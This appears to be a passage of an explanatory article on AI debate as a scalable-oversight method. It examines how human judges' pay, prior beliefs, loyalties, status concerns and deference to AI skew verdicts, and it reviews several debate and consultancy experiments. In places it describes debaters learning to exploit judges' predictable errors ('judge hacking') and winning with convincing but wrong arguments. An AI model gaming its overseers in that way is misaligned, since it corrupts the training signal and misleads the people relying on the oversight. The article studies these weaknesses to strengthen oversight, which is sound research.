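# How judges' motives, social pressure and status concerns can bias AI debate

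## What does a human judge do in AI debate, and why do the judge's motives matter?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and decides which one wins, and training rewards the winner. Over many debates, both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

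Developers usually train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and the ratings serve as the training signal. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing faults the rater would miss.

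### How a debate runs

In the 2018 protocol, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning. The judge's instructions can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

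*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Red objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska seems to be winning. Blue answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no reply, so Blue wins. The judge has heard nothing about prices, beaches or flight times, but the verdict is still informative because a skilled Red would have raised a better objection if there had been one.

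Irving and Askell hope that the most convincing play in this game yields true and useful answers. Their hope rests on a claim from the 2018 paper that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, debaters who lie will lose, and training will eliminate lying. But the debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so training favors true answers only if the judge does.

The mathematics of the proposal has the same dependence built into it. Treat the judge as a function H, which takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if the first debater wins. In a debate of two statements, the first debater can force a win when

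∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some opening statement x survives every possible reply y. Longer debates add further quantifiers. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE (roughly, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes), even though the judge only ever makes quick checks. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit. The theorem also has a condition that is easy to read past: for each problem, one can *choose* a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. With people, nobody chooses H. If a particular judge returns "Alaska" whatever Blue writes, then optimal play produces Alaska.

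A judge's biases can also affect debates the judge never sees. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Anything that biased the human verdicts used for training would then bias the model's verdicts too.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell describe two possible outcomes of debate, depending on how the judge responds to their own biases. If the judge is willing to adjust once someone points out a bias, debates could end up unbiased, because the honest debater will point it out. If the judge is happy to accept whatever reinforces a bias, debates could end up more biased than the judge's unaided opinion. The best strategy against such a judge might be a quite malicious argument that is convincing, wrong, and fitted to the judge's weaknesses. In this picture, debate amplifies the quality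 of the judge's thinking, improving it above some threshold and worsening it below.

They warn that the threshold is only an intuition, and they don't know which side of it people are on. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. The 2018 paper raises the same doubt under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" It also describes one way judging could fail. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, the honest side may build on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

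Some results from AI debate do look like amplification, though the judges were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave AI judges a true or a false general belief about a topic and then showed them debates on a narrower claim. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy in the false-belief group from 3.5% to 20.2%, which is hard to explain with one threshold for all judges. Also, a belief that researchers insert through a prompt may not affect a judge in the same way as one a person has held for years.

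The judges in Irving and Askell's good and bad cases both start out biased, and differ mostly in whether they want to be corrected. A very able person could therefore fall below the threshold on a question where they don't want to be corrected.

### Inability and motive

A judge can fail because the debate is too hard. Irving and Askell report an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which even the layperson who sat through it mistook the liar for the honest expert. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw the result identified the honest side.

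That remedy works for a judge who wants to know the right answer. But a judge may have a reason not to learn it or not to say it. Psychologists call the wish to reach the correct verdict an accuracy motive, and the wish to reach a particular verdict regardless of the evidence a directional motive. Debate is designed for judges who act mainly on the accuracy motive. Five other motives may compete with it: personal reward, attachment to a prior belief, loyalty to a group, the wish to look competent, and fear of disapproval.

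The judge's motives, social pressure and status concerns can each make the holiday debate go wrong. Suppose the judge is choosing where to go on a staff trip, and Bali is the right answer because an expedited passport would arrive in time.

- **Personal reward.** The judge earns a flat fee per verdict. Reading on costs time and earns nothing, so the judge stops at Red's passport objection and awards Alaska.
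- **Prior belief.** The judge has been sure for years that passport offices miss every deadline. Red's claim passes without question, while Blue's needs proof that the judge would never have asked of Red.
- **Group loyalty.** The judge's department has been campaigning for Alaska against a rival department that wants Bali. A vote for Bali would feel like changing sides.
- **Looking competent.** Blue's case turns on entry rules that the judge cannot follow. Colleagues will read the transcript, with the judge's questions in it, so the judge asks none and goes with whichever debater sounded surer.
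- **Fear of disapproval.** Blue has convinced the judge. But the office regards a beach resort at company expense as indecent, and the judge writes "Alaska".

A secret ballot might be enough to recover the right verdict from a judge who knows the answer but withholds it for fear of disapproval. It would not help with a judge who stopped reading, because that judge has no right answer to reveal. This second judge has no directional motive, since either verdict suits them equally well, but their error still predictably favours whichever side makes the last strong point before their patience runs out.

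Predictable errors by judges matter because debaters are trained on the judges' verdicts. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) distinguishes noise in human answers, which a protocol can average out with enough samples, from systematic error, which remains however many samples are taken. If judges pick the honest debater in 60 of every 100 debates on some topic and their mistakes are scattered, training still rewards honesty on average. If a shared motive lowers that figure to 30, training rewards dishonesty, and collecting more verdicts reinforces it. Debaters can then learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

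A laboratory can choose judges who care about AI safety and pay them in ways that reward getting the answer right, but caring about safety can also bias them. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AI systems, and Irving has remarked that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A researcher who judges a debate over whether such a scheme works may badly want one of the answers to be true.

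### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether having an opponent in a debate helps, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced the one most later studies use, called consultancy. The judge sees the same question and the same two answers but talks to only one adviser, the consultant, who argues for a randomly assigned answer and so defends the wrong one half the time. In their version, the consultant can write twice as much per turn as a debater, so each round allows as much argument as a round of debate.

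Consultancy was designed as a worst case of ordinary RLHF, in which one person also faces one adviser of unknown reliability. With human debaters, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between the two methods. According to the survey of earlier experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agree more often with stronger consultants and lose accuracy as a result, so stronger consultants may widen the gap. A training signal from consultancy therefore risks amplifying the consultant's mistakes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) raises this danger for weak AI judges.

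Consultancy is also a rather weak baseline. A real assistant might be right far more than half the time, and an unopposed adviser would then do less damage. The comparison also measures only what an opponent adds for a given set of judges, so it can miss the effect of their motives. If loyalty to a group lowers accuracy by ten points in both debate and consultancy, the difference between the two stays the same. An experimenter has to vary the judges' motives to detect that effect.

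### Which motives have researchers tested in AI debate?

Researchers have done this properly with human judges for only one of the five, prior belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and had about half of the judges start from a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a drop well within chance. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the changes in accuracy are harder to compare than the final figures.

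Neither study varied what a judge earned, who was watching or which side the judge's own group took. Michael and colleagues removed most such pressures. Their debates concerned science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five points of even odds. The university paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, a leaderboard ranked them by how well their stated probabilities matched the truth, and participants could not see one another's identities until they had filled in a feedback form. The 84% accuracy therefore comes from judges who had little reason to want anything except the right answer.

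The evidence on personal reward, group loyalty, the wish to look competent and fear of disapproval comes mainly from juries, committees and laboratory psychology, not from people judging AI debaters. The closest to a direct test of peer pressure comes from Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. This is a kind of conformity, but a language model doesn't have to face its colleagues afterwards, so the result cannot show how much of human conformity comes from fear of disapproval.

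The gap extends beyond debate. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls the cognitive and social properties of human judgments in AI training "strikingly under-examined". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that funds work on the question. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, attributes systematic human error to sources such as idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. These are only examples, but they do not include pay, loyalty or reputation.

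## How do a judge's personal rewards affect the verdict?

Personal reward is the easiest motive for a laboratory to change among those that compete with accuracy, because the laboratory sets the judge's pay. It is also the only one measured in dollars, so one can calculate how large a private gain must be to change a verdict.

### What judges gain and lose

Many of the human judges in recent debate experiments are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through a website. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both recruited judges through one of these sites, Prolific. A worker who is paid a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by finishing sooner. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges earned $4.50 for a task meant to take 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. A judge who finished in ten minutes would have earned $27 an hour. The experimenters made judges wait a minimum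 time on every turn and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, which limits the gain from skimming but doesn't remove it.

Crowd workers also have to protect their approval rate, because researchers approve or reject each submission and many tasks are open only to workers with a high rate. Carro and colleagues required 95% and checked every submission by hand before approving it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had a threshold of 100%, so one past rejection excluded a worker. Neither team describes rejecting anyone for a wrong verdict. But workers can't be sure in advance that a wrong verdict won't be rejected, and a nervous one might choose whichever verdict looks easier to defend. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

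Judges who work for longer may want to keep the job. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 judges, who were paid $35 an hour and selected partly for how well they agreed with other annotators. Agreement is a sensible test of quality when most annotators are right, but it also gives judges who know about the test a reason to guess what the others will say.

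A judge's largest personal rewards probably come from having a stake in the result. Irving's remark about optimism over new safety schemes applies here, because safety researchers would judge AI-written safety research. Some of them will have spent years on the scheme under review, or will hold shares in a company waiting to release the model.

Optimism is especially dangerous in safety assessments. In most fields, the next experiment can correct a bad judgment. But an overly favourable safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Their argument is about flawed human judgment in general and doesn't assume that reviewers want a particular answer. Reviewers who want a favourable answer would add errors that mostly lean towards "safe".

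### What it takes to flip a vote

Suppose a judge earns $0.50 for a correct vote, the bonus in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. After reading the debate, the judge is 70% sure that A is right. A vote for A earns 0.7 × $0.50 = $0.35 on average, and a vote for B earns 0.3 × $0.50 = $0.15. Voting against their own belief therefore costs the judge $0.20, and any private gain above $0.20 flips the vote. For a judge with confidence p in the likelier answer and a bonus of b, the threshold is

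(2p − 1) × b.

The threshold is $0.45 when the judge is 95% confident, but only $0.05 when the judge is 55% confident. So the bonus protects the verdict least when the judge is unsure, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

A judge's private gain can be saved time. At $18 an hour, a judge earns $0.20 in 40 seconds. The incentive to keep reading is even weaker. If the last exchange of a debate would raise the judge's chance of being right from 60% to 70%, reading it adds $0.05 to the expected bonus, or ten seconds' pay. A judge who cared only about money would skip it. Many judges read to the end anyway, but for reasons other than a bonus of this size.

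If a judge has a stake in the verdict, the threshold can be too high to meet. For example, a researcher might be 70% sure that a safety scheme fails but own shares that will gain $10,000 if the verdict is that it works. By the same formula, the bonus for a correct vote would have to exceed $25,000 to keep the vote honest, so finding a judge without shares would be much cheaper.

### Paying for a probability

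Many experimenters ask judges for a probability instead of a vote, because it also shows how sure they are. They then need a formula that turns the probability into a payment. One option is to pay $0.50 × (1 − squared error), where the error is the gap between the reported probability of A and the truth, counted as 1 if A is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the judge believes p and reports r, the average payment is

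0.50 × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = 0.50 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p. The judge therefore earns the most on average by reporting honestly, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

Honest reporting earns a judge only slightly more than distorted reporting. A judge who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects $0.395. Reporting 0.5 instead, which hides everything the judge learned from the debate, lowers that to $0.375, a loss of two cents. Reporting 0.6 costs half a cent. The loss grows with the square of the distortion, so a judge who shades a report by a few points loses almost nothing.

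Probabilities are easier to corrupt than votes in one respect. A private gain changes a vote only if it reaches the threshold, but under the squared-error payment any private gain shifts the report. If the judge gains g per unit of shading towards B, shading by s earns g × s and costs b × s², where b is the bonus. The most profitable amount is therefore s = g/(2b), which is above zero for any g above zero. At a bonus of $0.50, a private gain of two cents for every ten points of shading is enough to move the report from 0.7 to 0.5.

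How the laboratory uses the reported probability also matters. If it declares the side above 50% the winner, the judge can make B win by reporting 0.49, which costs the judge 2.2 cents. Flipping a paid vote cost 20 cents. A laboratory that needs only a winner therefore gets about nine times as much protection from the same $0.50 by paying for the vote.

Michael and colleagues used a different proper scoring rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to prolong the debate. Under this rule, the average loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A judge who believes 70% but reports 50% loses 0.12 points on average, slightly more than the penalty for two extra rounds. The logarithmic rule penalizes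 false certainty much more heavily than the squared-error rule, and a judge who puts 100% on the wrong answer loses infinitely many points. But small departures from an honest report still lose very little on average, as they do under the squared-error rule.

Judges also have to understand the scoring rule. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges found a quadratic score confusing, and many thought that maximum confidence always earned the most. A judge who believes this will overstate their confidence to try to earn as much as possible.

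A proper scoring rule can reveal only what the judge believes. If wishful thinking has already raised a researcher's confidence in a safety scheme from 50% to 70%, the researcher will expect the best score from honestly reporting 70%.

### How debate experiments paid their judges

Michael and colleagues combined an hourly wage with a leaderboard. Their 19 participants, who served as both judges and debaters, all worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team and one was a master's student.

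Many of the judges knew the debaters. They had set hours each week for debating and met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong. Hiding names until the end of each debate made favouritism harder, although teammates may have recognised each other's writing. Secrecy also mattered because the judges were themselves ranked as debaters. A debater's score depended on the probability that the judge gave their answer, so a judge who recognised a close rival could have lowered that rival's rank by giving their answer a low probability.

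The six researchers also had a stake in the result because they were testing whether debate beats consultancy. Any judge can tell which of the two they are in. Nothing suggests that this changed their verdicts. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was still just significant (p = 0.049) after controlling for who was judging. But that control accounts for differences in skill between judges, and would not correct for a judge who tried a little harder in debates.

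These judges often stopped too soon, even though an hourly wage removes the reason to rush. In 33% of the human debates that they got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had convinced them. Michael and colleagues had set the penalty for continuing low enough that a judge at 90% confidence would gain from another round if it added two points of confidence. They suspect that they failed to account for the time and effort another round takes. If so, this is the closest that AI debate research comes to showing that a judge's wish to save time and effort contributes to wrong verdicts, though the explanation is a guess made afterwards and the debaters were human. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round and increasing the reward for being right.

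In consultancy, the same judges seem to have made the opposite mistake and continued for too long. Their average score in human consultancy was −1.24 after four rounds, while a judge who declared 50–50 at the start and left would have scored −1. The average in human debate was −0.89. The leaderboard evidently had only a weak influence on how long judges continued.

Good hourly pay doesn't guarantee attention either. The judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and inattention contributed to a quarter of those errors. In Michael and colleagues' study, it contributed to 38% of the errors in human debates. The judges may have been tired or bored, but conscientious judges faced with long transcripts could also produce these figures.

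Average pay in Carro and colleagues' five experiments ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour. They sometimes raised it so that people would turn up on time for group sessions, and they gave some judges bonuses, but they don't describe paying anyone for accuracy. Debate still improved the judges' accuracy, so it can apparently help without a cash reward for the right answer.

None of these experiments compared judges on different pay, so the effect of the pay is unknown. In the oversight experiments of *Confirmation bias*, a bonus had no detectable effect.

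### Do larger payments reduce bias?

If a laboratory raised the bonus from $0.50 to $5 per debate, a judge who believed 0.7 but reported 0.5 would lose 20 cents instead of two. That makes dishonesty more expensive, but it may not make an honest judge more accurate.

The best evidence on how a judge's rewards affect the verdict comes from laboratory psychology, not AI debate. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on four well-known reasoning errors. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 7.8%, but people usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Payment was all or nothing, partly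 because people seem to understand simple payment rules better than scoring rules.

Each student first worked on one type of problem for no bonus. The experimenters then randomly offered each student a bonus of either up to $1.30 or up to $130 on a different type of problem. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

Students with $130 at stake took about 40% longer to answer, but in five of the six tasks their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of students playing for $1.30. In the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even at the highest stakes, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. Sixty-eight experimental economists and economics-trained students had predicted a 25% improvement from each step up in pay.

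This is discouraging for errors that come from misunderstanding the argument, since spending more time on it would mostly not correct them. More money might well stop a judge from ending a debate too early, though, since the students did put in more time.

But Enke and colleagues chose biases that are "cognitive in nature, rather than preference-based". Their participants in Nairobi, for example, had no reason to want the cancer risk to be 80%. A judge who wants a particular answer to win may already know the right one, or be able to see it with a little effort. A bonus then only has to outweigh the judge's reason for not saying it. Enke and colleagues note that high stakes often do change behaviour in tasks that depend on preferences or strategy, and payment narrows the gap between partisans' answers to factual questions. It is reasonable to expect large bonuses to work better on judges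 who misreport their beliefs than on judges who hold false ones, though no debate experiment has tested this.

### Paying judges when there is no answer key

All the payments for accuracy described so far require someone to have the answer. Even then, the judge earns money for matching the answer key, which is not always the same as being right. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and 13% of the mistaken debates involved a faulty question. In real oversight, there will often be no answer key. AISI treats human error in training signals as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules under which people with their own interests produce a good collective result. Economists have several methods that might help, but they have not been tested in AI debate.

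The simplest method is to mix in questions with known answers. If one debate in ten has a known answer and the judge can't tell which, the laboratory can pay $5 for a correct verdict on those debates and no bonus on the rest. A judge who is 70% sure of one answer but votes for the other still loses $0.20 on average, as before. But the questions with known answers are ones that somebody could check. A safety researcher could judge those honestly and still lean towards "it works" on the one scheme they care about, if they can recognise it.

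A laboratory can also wait to pay the judge until the truth comes out. That might work for a debate over whether an experiment will replicate. It works badly for safety verdicts, because the truth about a dangerous system may come out only after the damage, when it is too late for a bonus to matter. It also gives a judge who wants to be paid a reason to say "safe", because if the verdict is "unsafe" and the developer shelves the system, nobody finds out whether the judge was right.

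Other methods pay judges according to one another's verdicts. If two judges read the same debate separately, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each judge independently has a 70% chance of forming the right impression, then the two will form the same impression with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With $0.50 for a matching verdict, and assuming the other judge votes honestly, an honest vote earns $0.29 on average and a dishonest one $0.21. Judges therefore still earn more by voting honestly, even without an answer key, but the difference is eight cents instead of twenty.

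Paying judges for matching each other's votes gives a judge a reason to conform when they expect the others to be wrong. In the staff trip example, Bali was the right answer. A judge who is convinced of that but expects 80% of colleagues to vote for Alaska can expect to earn $0.10 by voting honestly and $0.40 by going along. The judges could even agree to vote for whichever debater speaks first and collect $0.50 every time without reading anything.

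Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, partly solves this problem. The laboratory uses one judge's verdict to forecast another's, then pays the first judge according to the forecast's accuracy, measured with a proper scoring rule. A judge can then earn well from an unpopular verdict if it raises the forecast probability that another judge will give the same one. But the laboratory has to know in advance how closely judges' impressions are correlated.

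Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, avoids that requirement by asking each judge for a verdict and a prediction of how the other judges will vote. A verdict scores well if it is more common than the judges predicted. Say 40% of a large panel vote for Bali when everyone predicted 25%. With base-2 logarithms, each Bali voter scores log₂(0.40/0.25) = +0.68, and each Alaska voter scores log₂(0.60/0.75) = −0.32, although Alaska has the majority. A second score rewards accurate predictions. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so someone who favours Bali will expect the panel to underestimate Bali's support, and will expect to gain by voting for it. Honest voting is a judge's best strategy only if the other judges are honest too, and the proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same background beliefs.

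Neither method uses the right answer, so neither can correct a bias that the judges share. Suppose 80% of the panel sincerely favour Alaska because they wrongly believe that passport offices miss every deadline, and everyone predicted that 65% would favour it. The Alaska voters each score +0.30, and the judges who got it right each score −0.81. The judges have reported their opinions honestly, but the laboratory has paid the most to those who were wrong. To discover this, it would need some debates with known answers in which the same false belief misleads judges.

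## How much do judges' prior beliefs decide the outcome?

A good payment rule gets judges to report what they believe, but some of their beliefs will be false before the debate starts. A judge's prior belief sets their starting point, which is unavoidable and often sensible. It can also lead them to give more weight to arguments that support it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, a term that also covers looking mainly for evidence that fits the belief.

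### The death penalty experiment

The classic demonstration is a psychology experiment without AI. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read two studies the researchers had invented about whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For some students, the before-and-after study showed deterrence and the study of neighbours showed the opposite. For the rest, the results were swapped.

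Students rated whichever study supported their view of the death penalty as better conducted and more convincing. Supporters judged the same study design sound when the results showed deterrence and flawed when they didn't. After reading the same mixed evidence, both supporters and opponents said they held their original view more strongly.

The last finding is less secure than the first because the students estimated their own change of mind. Arthur Miller and colleagues, in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), again found lopsided ratings of the evidence, but saw little polarisation when they measured attitudes before and after reading. The lopsided ratings alone are still a concern for AI debate, since every debate gives the judge mixed evidence.

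### How two honest judges can disagree

Being harder on evidence that contradicts one's beliefs is sometimes reasonable. A physicist who reads that a particle travelled faster than light will suspect the equipment, and will usually be right. But someone who dismisses contrary evidence because of a belief, and then becomes surer of the belief because the remaining evidence supports it, makes the mistake of counting the belief twice.

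Honest judges can therefore disagree about a debate without either being biased. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the staff trip debate, in which Bali is the right answer. Ana has had bad experiences with passport offices and gives Bali a 20% chance beforehand. Ben gives it 50%. They read the same transcript and agree on its strength: a debate like this one would be three times as likely if Bali were right as if Alaska were. Bayes' rule gives

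odds after the debate = odds before × L,

where L is that factor of three. Ana's odds on Bali go from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%, and Ben's go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Ana votes for Alaska and Ben votes for Bali.

More evidence would bring their beliefs closer. After a second, independent debate of the same strength, Ana would be at 69% and Ben at 90%, and both would vote for Bali. If Ana had a confirmation bias that made her treat every such debate as evenly balanced, she would stay at 20% however many she read.

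In general, an honest judge votes for the right answer only if they gave it more than a 1/(1 + L) chance before the debate. This threshold is 25% when L is 3, and 10% when L is 9. A weak debate therefore leaves the verdict largely to the judge's prior, even if the judge reasons perfectly.

### Judges with opposite views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people in the United States to find their 68 mainstream and sceptical judges. Each judge read a claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and could ask questions before answering again. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every debater and consultant, and had sources to cite. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

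| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. But debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made their judgments worse.

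The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start. A correct general view evidently doesn't help much in judging particular claims. For example, someone who rightly thinks that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

The judge's first answer to the specific claim predicted the verdict much better than their general view of COVID-19 did. Judges kept their first answer in 74% of debates. By the session counts, judges who began with the right answer finished with it 85% of the time, while those who began with the wrong answer finished with the right one 45% of the time. Part of that gap must come from the claims, since a misleading claim can fool a judge both before and after a debate. Confidence also seems to have mattered. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence (though there were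 few of these) and 33.3% of those held strongly. Ana and Ben would show the same pattern, so it isn't proof of confirmation bias.

In the same counts, debate's advantage came from judges who began with the right answer. After debate, 85% of them still had it, compared with 69% after consultancy. Consultancy corrected 46% of wrong first answers, about as many as debate did. An opponent apparently stops a wrong adviser from talking judges out of the truth, but doesn't make it easier to correct a false belief. In fact, when an unopposed consultant was right and the judge was wrong, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. In debate, the honest side also had to overcome an opponent arguing for what the judge already believed.

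However, when a wrong consultant contradicted these judges after they had been right, they changed their minds about half the time. Mainstream judges did so more often than sceptics, perhaps because people who doubt official advice also doubt a lone AI adviser.

Debate also produced more accurate confidence ratings than consultancy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always declaring 50%. Judges were overconfident under both methods, especially when they claimed more than 80% confidence.

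The published version of the study adds climate change as a second topic. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The 10-point advantage was on the COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate seems to have been closer to 4.

### AI judges with human beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that matched their human judges in age, gender, education, politics, the type of area they lived in and views on COVID-19. With a persona, GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy after debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without one, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

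Personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more as people did, which limits their use for testing debates on simulated sceptics before recruiting real ones. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of debates. The persona made GPT-4o more accurate, for reasons that remain unclear, but that accuracy is poor evidence of how people with the persona's beliefs would respond.

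### Belief or loyalty?

Rahman and colleagues' design cannot separate judges' beliefs from their political loyalty, because both can lead to the same verdict. Views on COVID-19 in the United States tend to follow politics. A sceptic who rejects a claim about masks may find the evidence weak, or may not want to side with the other political camp, which psychologists call identity-protective reasoning.

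The researchers controlled for judges' political stance when they analysed consultancy, but used the type of area judges lived in instead when they analysed debate. Neither variable measures how much a judge minds disagreeing with their own side about a particular claim. Few people have a side on little-known subjects, so these subjects make it easier to separate the effect of belief from that of loyalty, and debate made Carro and colleagues' judges more accurate on them too. Together, the two experiments suggest that debate can correct some false beliefs, but neither shows how well it would work on judges who hold a belief out of loyalty to their side.

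### Expecting the AI to be right

A judge may have a strong opinion of whoever is answering a question, even without a view on the question itself. People who supervise a capable AI will generally expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* designed its two experiments to create that expectation by telling judges that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to a language model, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The experimenters had obtained the model's answers beforehand, and these were right on three of each person's four questions.

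The judges' accuracy was 55% before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. On the questions the model had got wrong, judges finished with the right answer in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it.

Reading both arguments made judges defer less. The experimenters measured deference by how far each judge's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) moved towards the model's answer. The average shift was 1.07 for judges who had read both arguments and 1.60 for those who hadn't, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 2.9 and 5.0 respectively. A judge who started at even odds and knew only that the model is right three times in four should multiply the odds by three.

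Judges who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the experimenters had not planned that comparison. Overall, their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other judges, and the difference was not significant. Their probabilities were slightly worse calibrated, probably because the other judges put more trust in a source that was usually right.

In Study 1, the experimenters told half of the judges that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model improved its own accuracy by at least ten points. The bonus had no significant effect, and nobody earned it, though one judge's method came within a fraction of a point of the threshold. Because the bonus didn't reward the judges' own accuracy, the result provides very little evidence about whether paying them for right answers would reduce deference.

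Copying a model that is usually right works well for someone who only wants answers, but a copied answer provides no useful training signal.

Deference can also look like skilled oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people talking to a model answered hard questions better than the people or the model alone. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found that, on factual questions, people took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Harder questions may take longer, but the pattern also fits people who answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy no longer improves on the model's own answers once the model knows everything they know.

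### When checking makes a wrong answer more convincing

Study 2 gave judges time to check GPT-4's answers. The experimenters hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, judges stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of the judges also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them test its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

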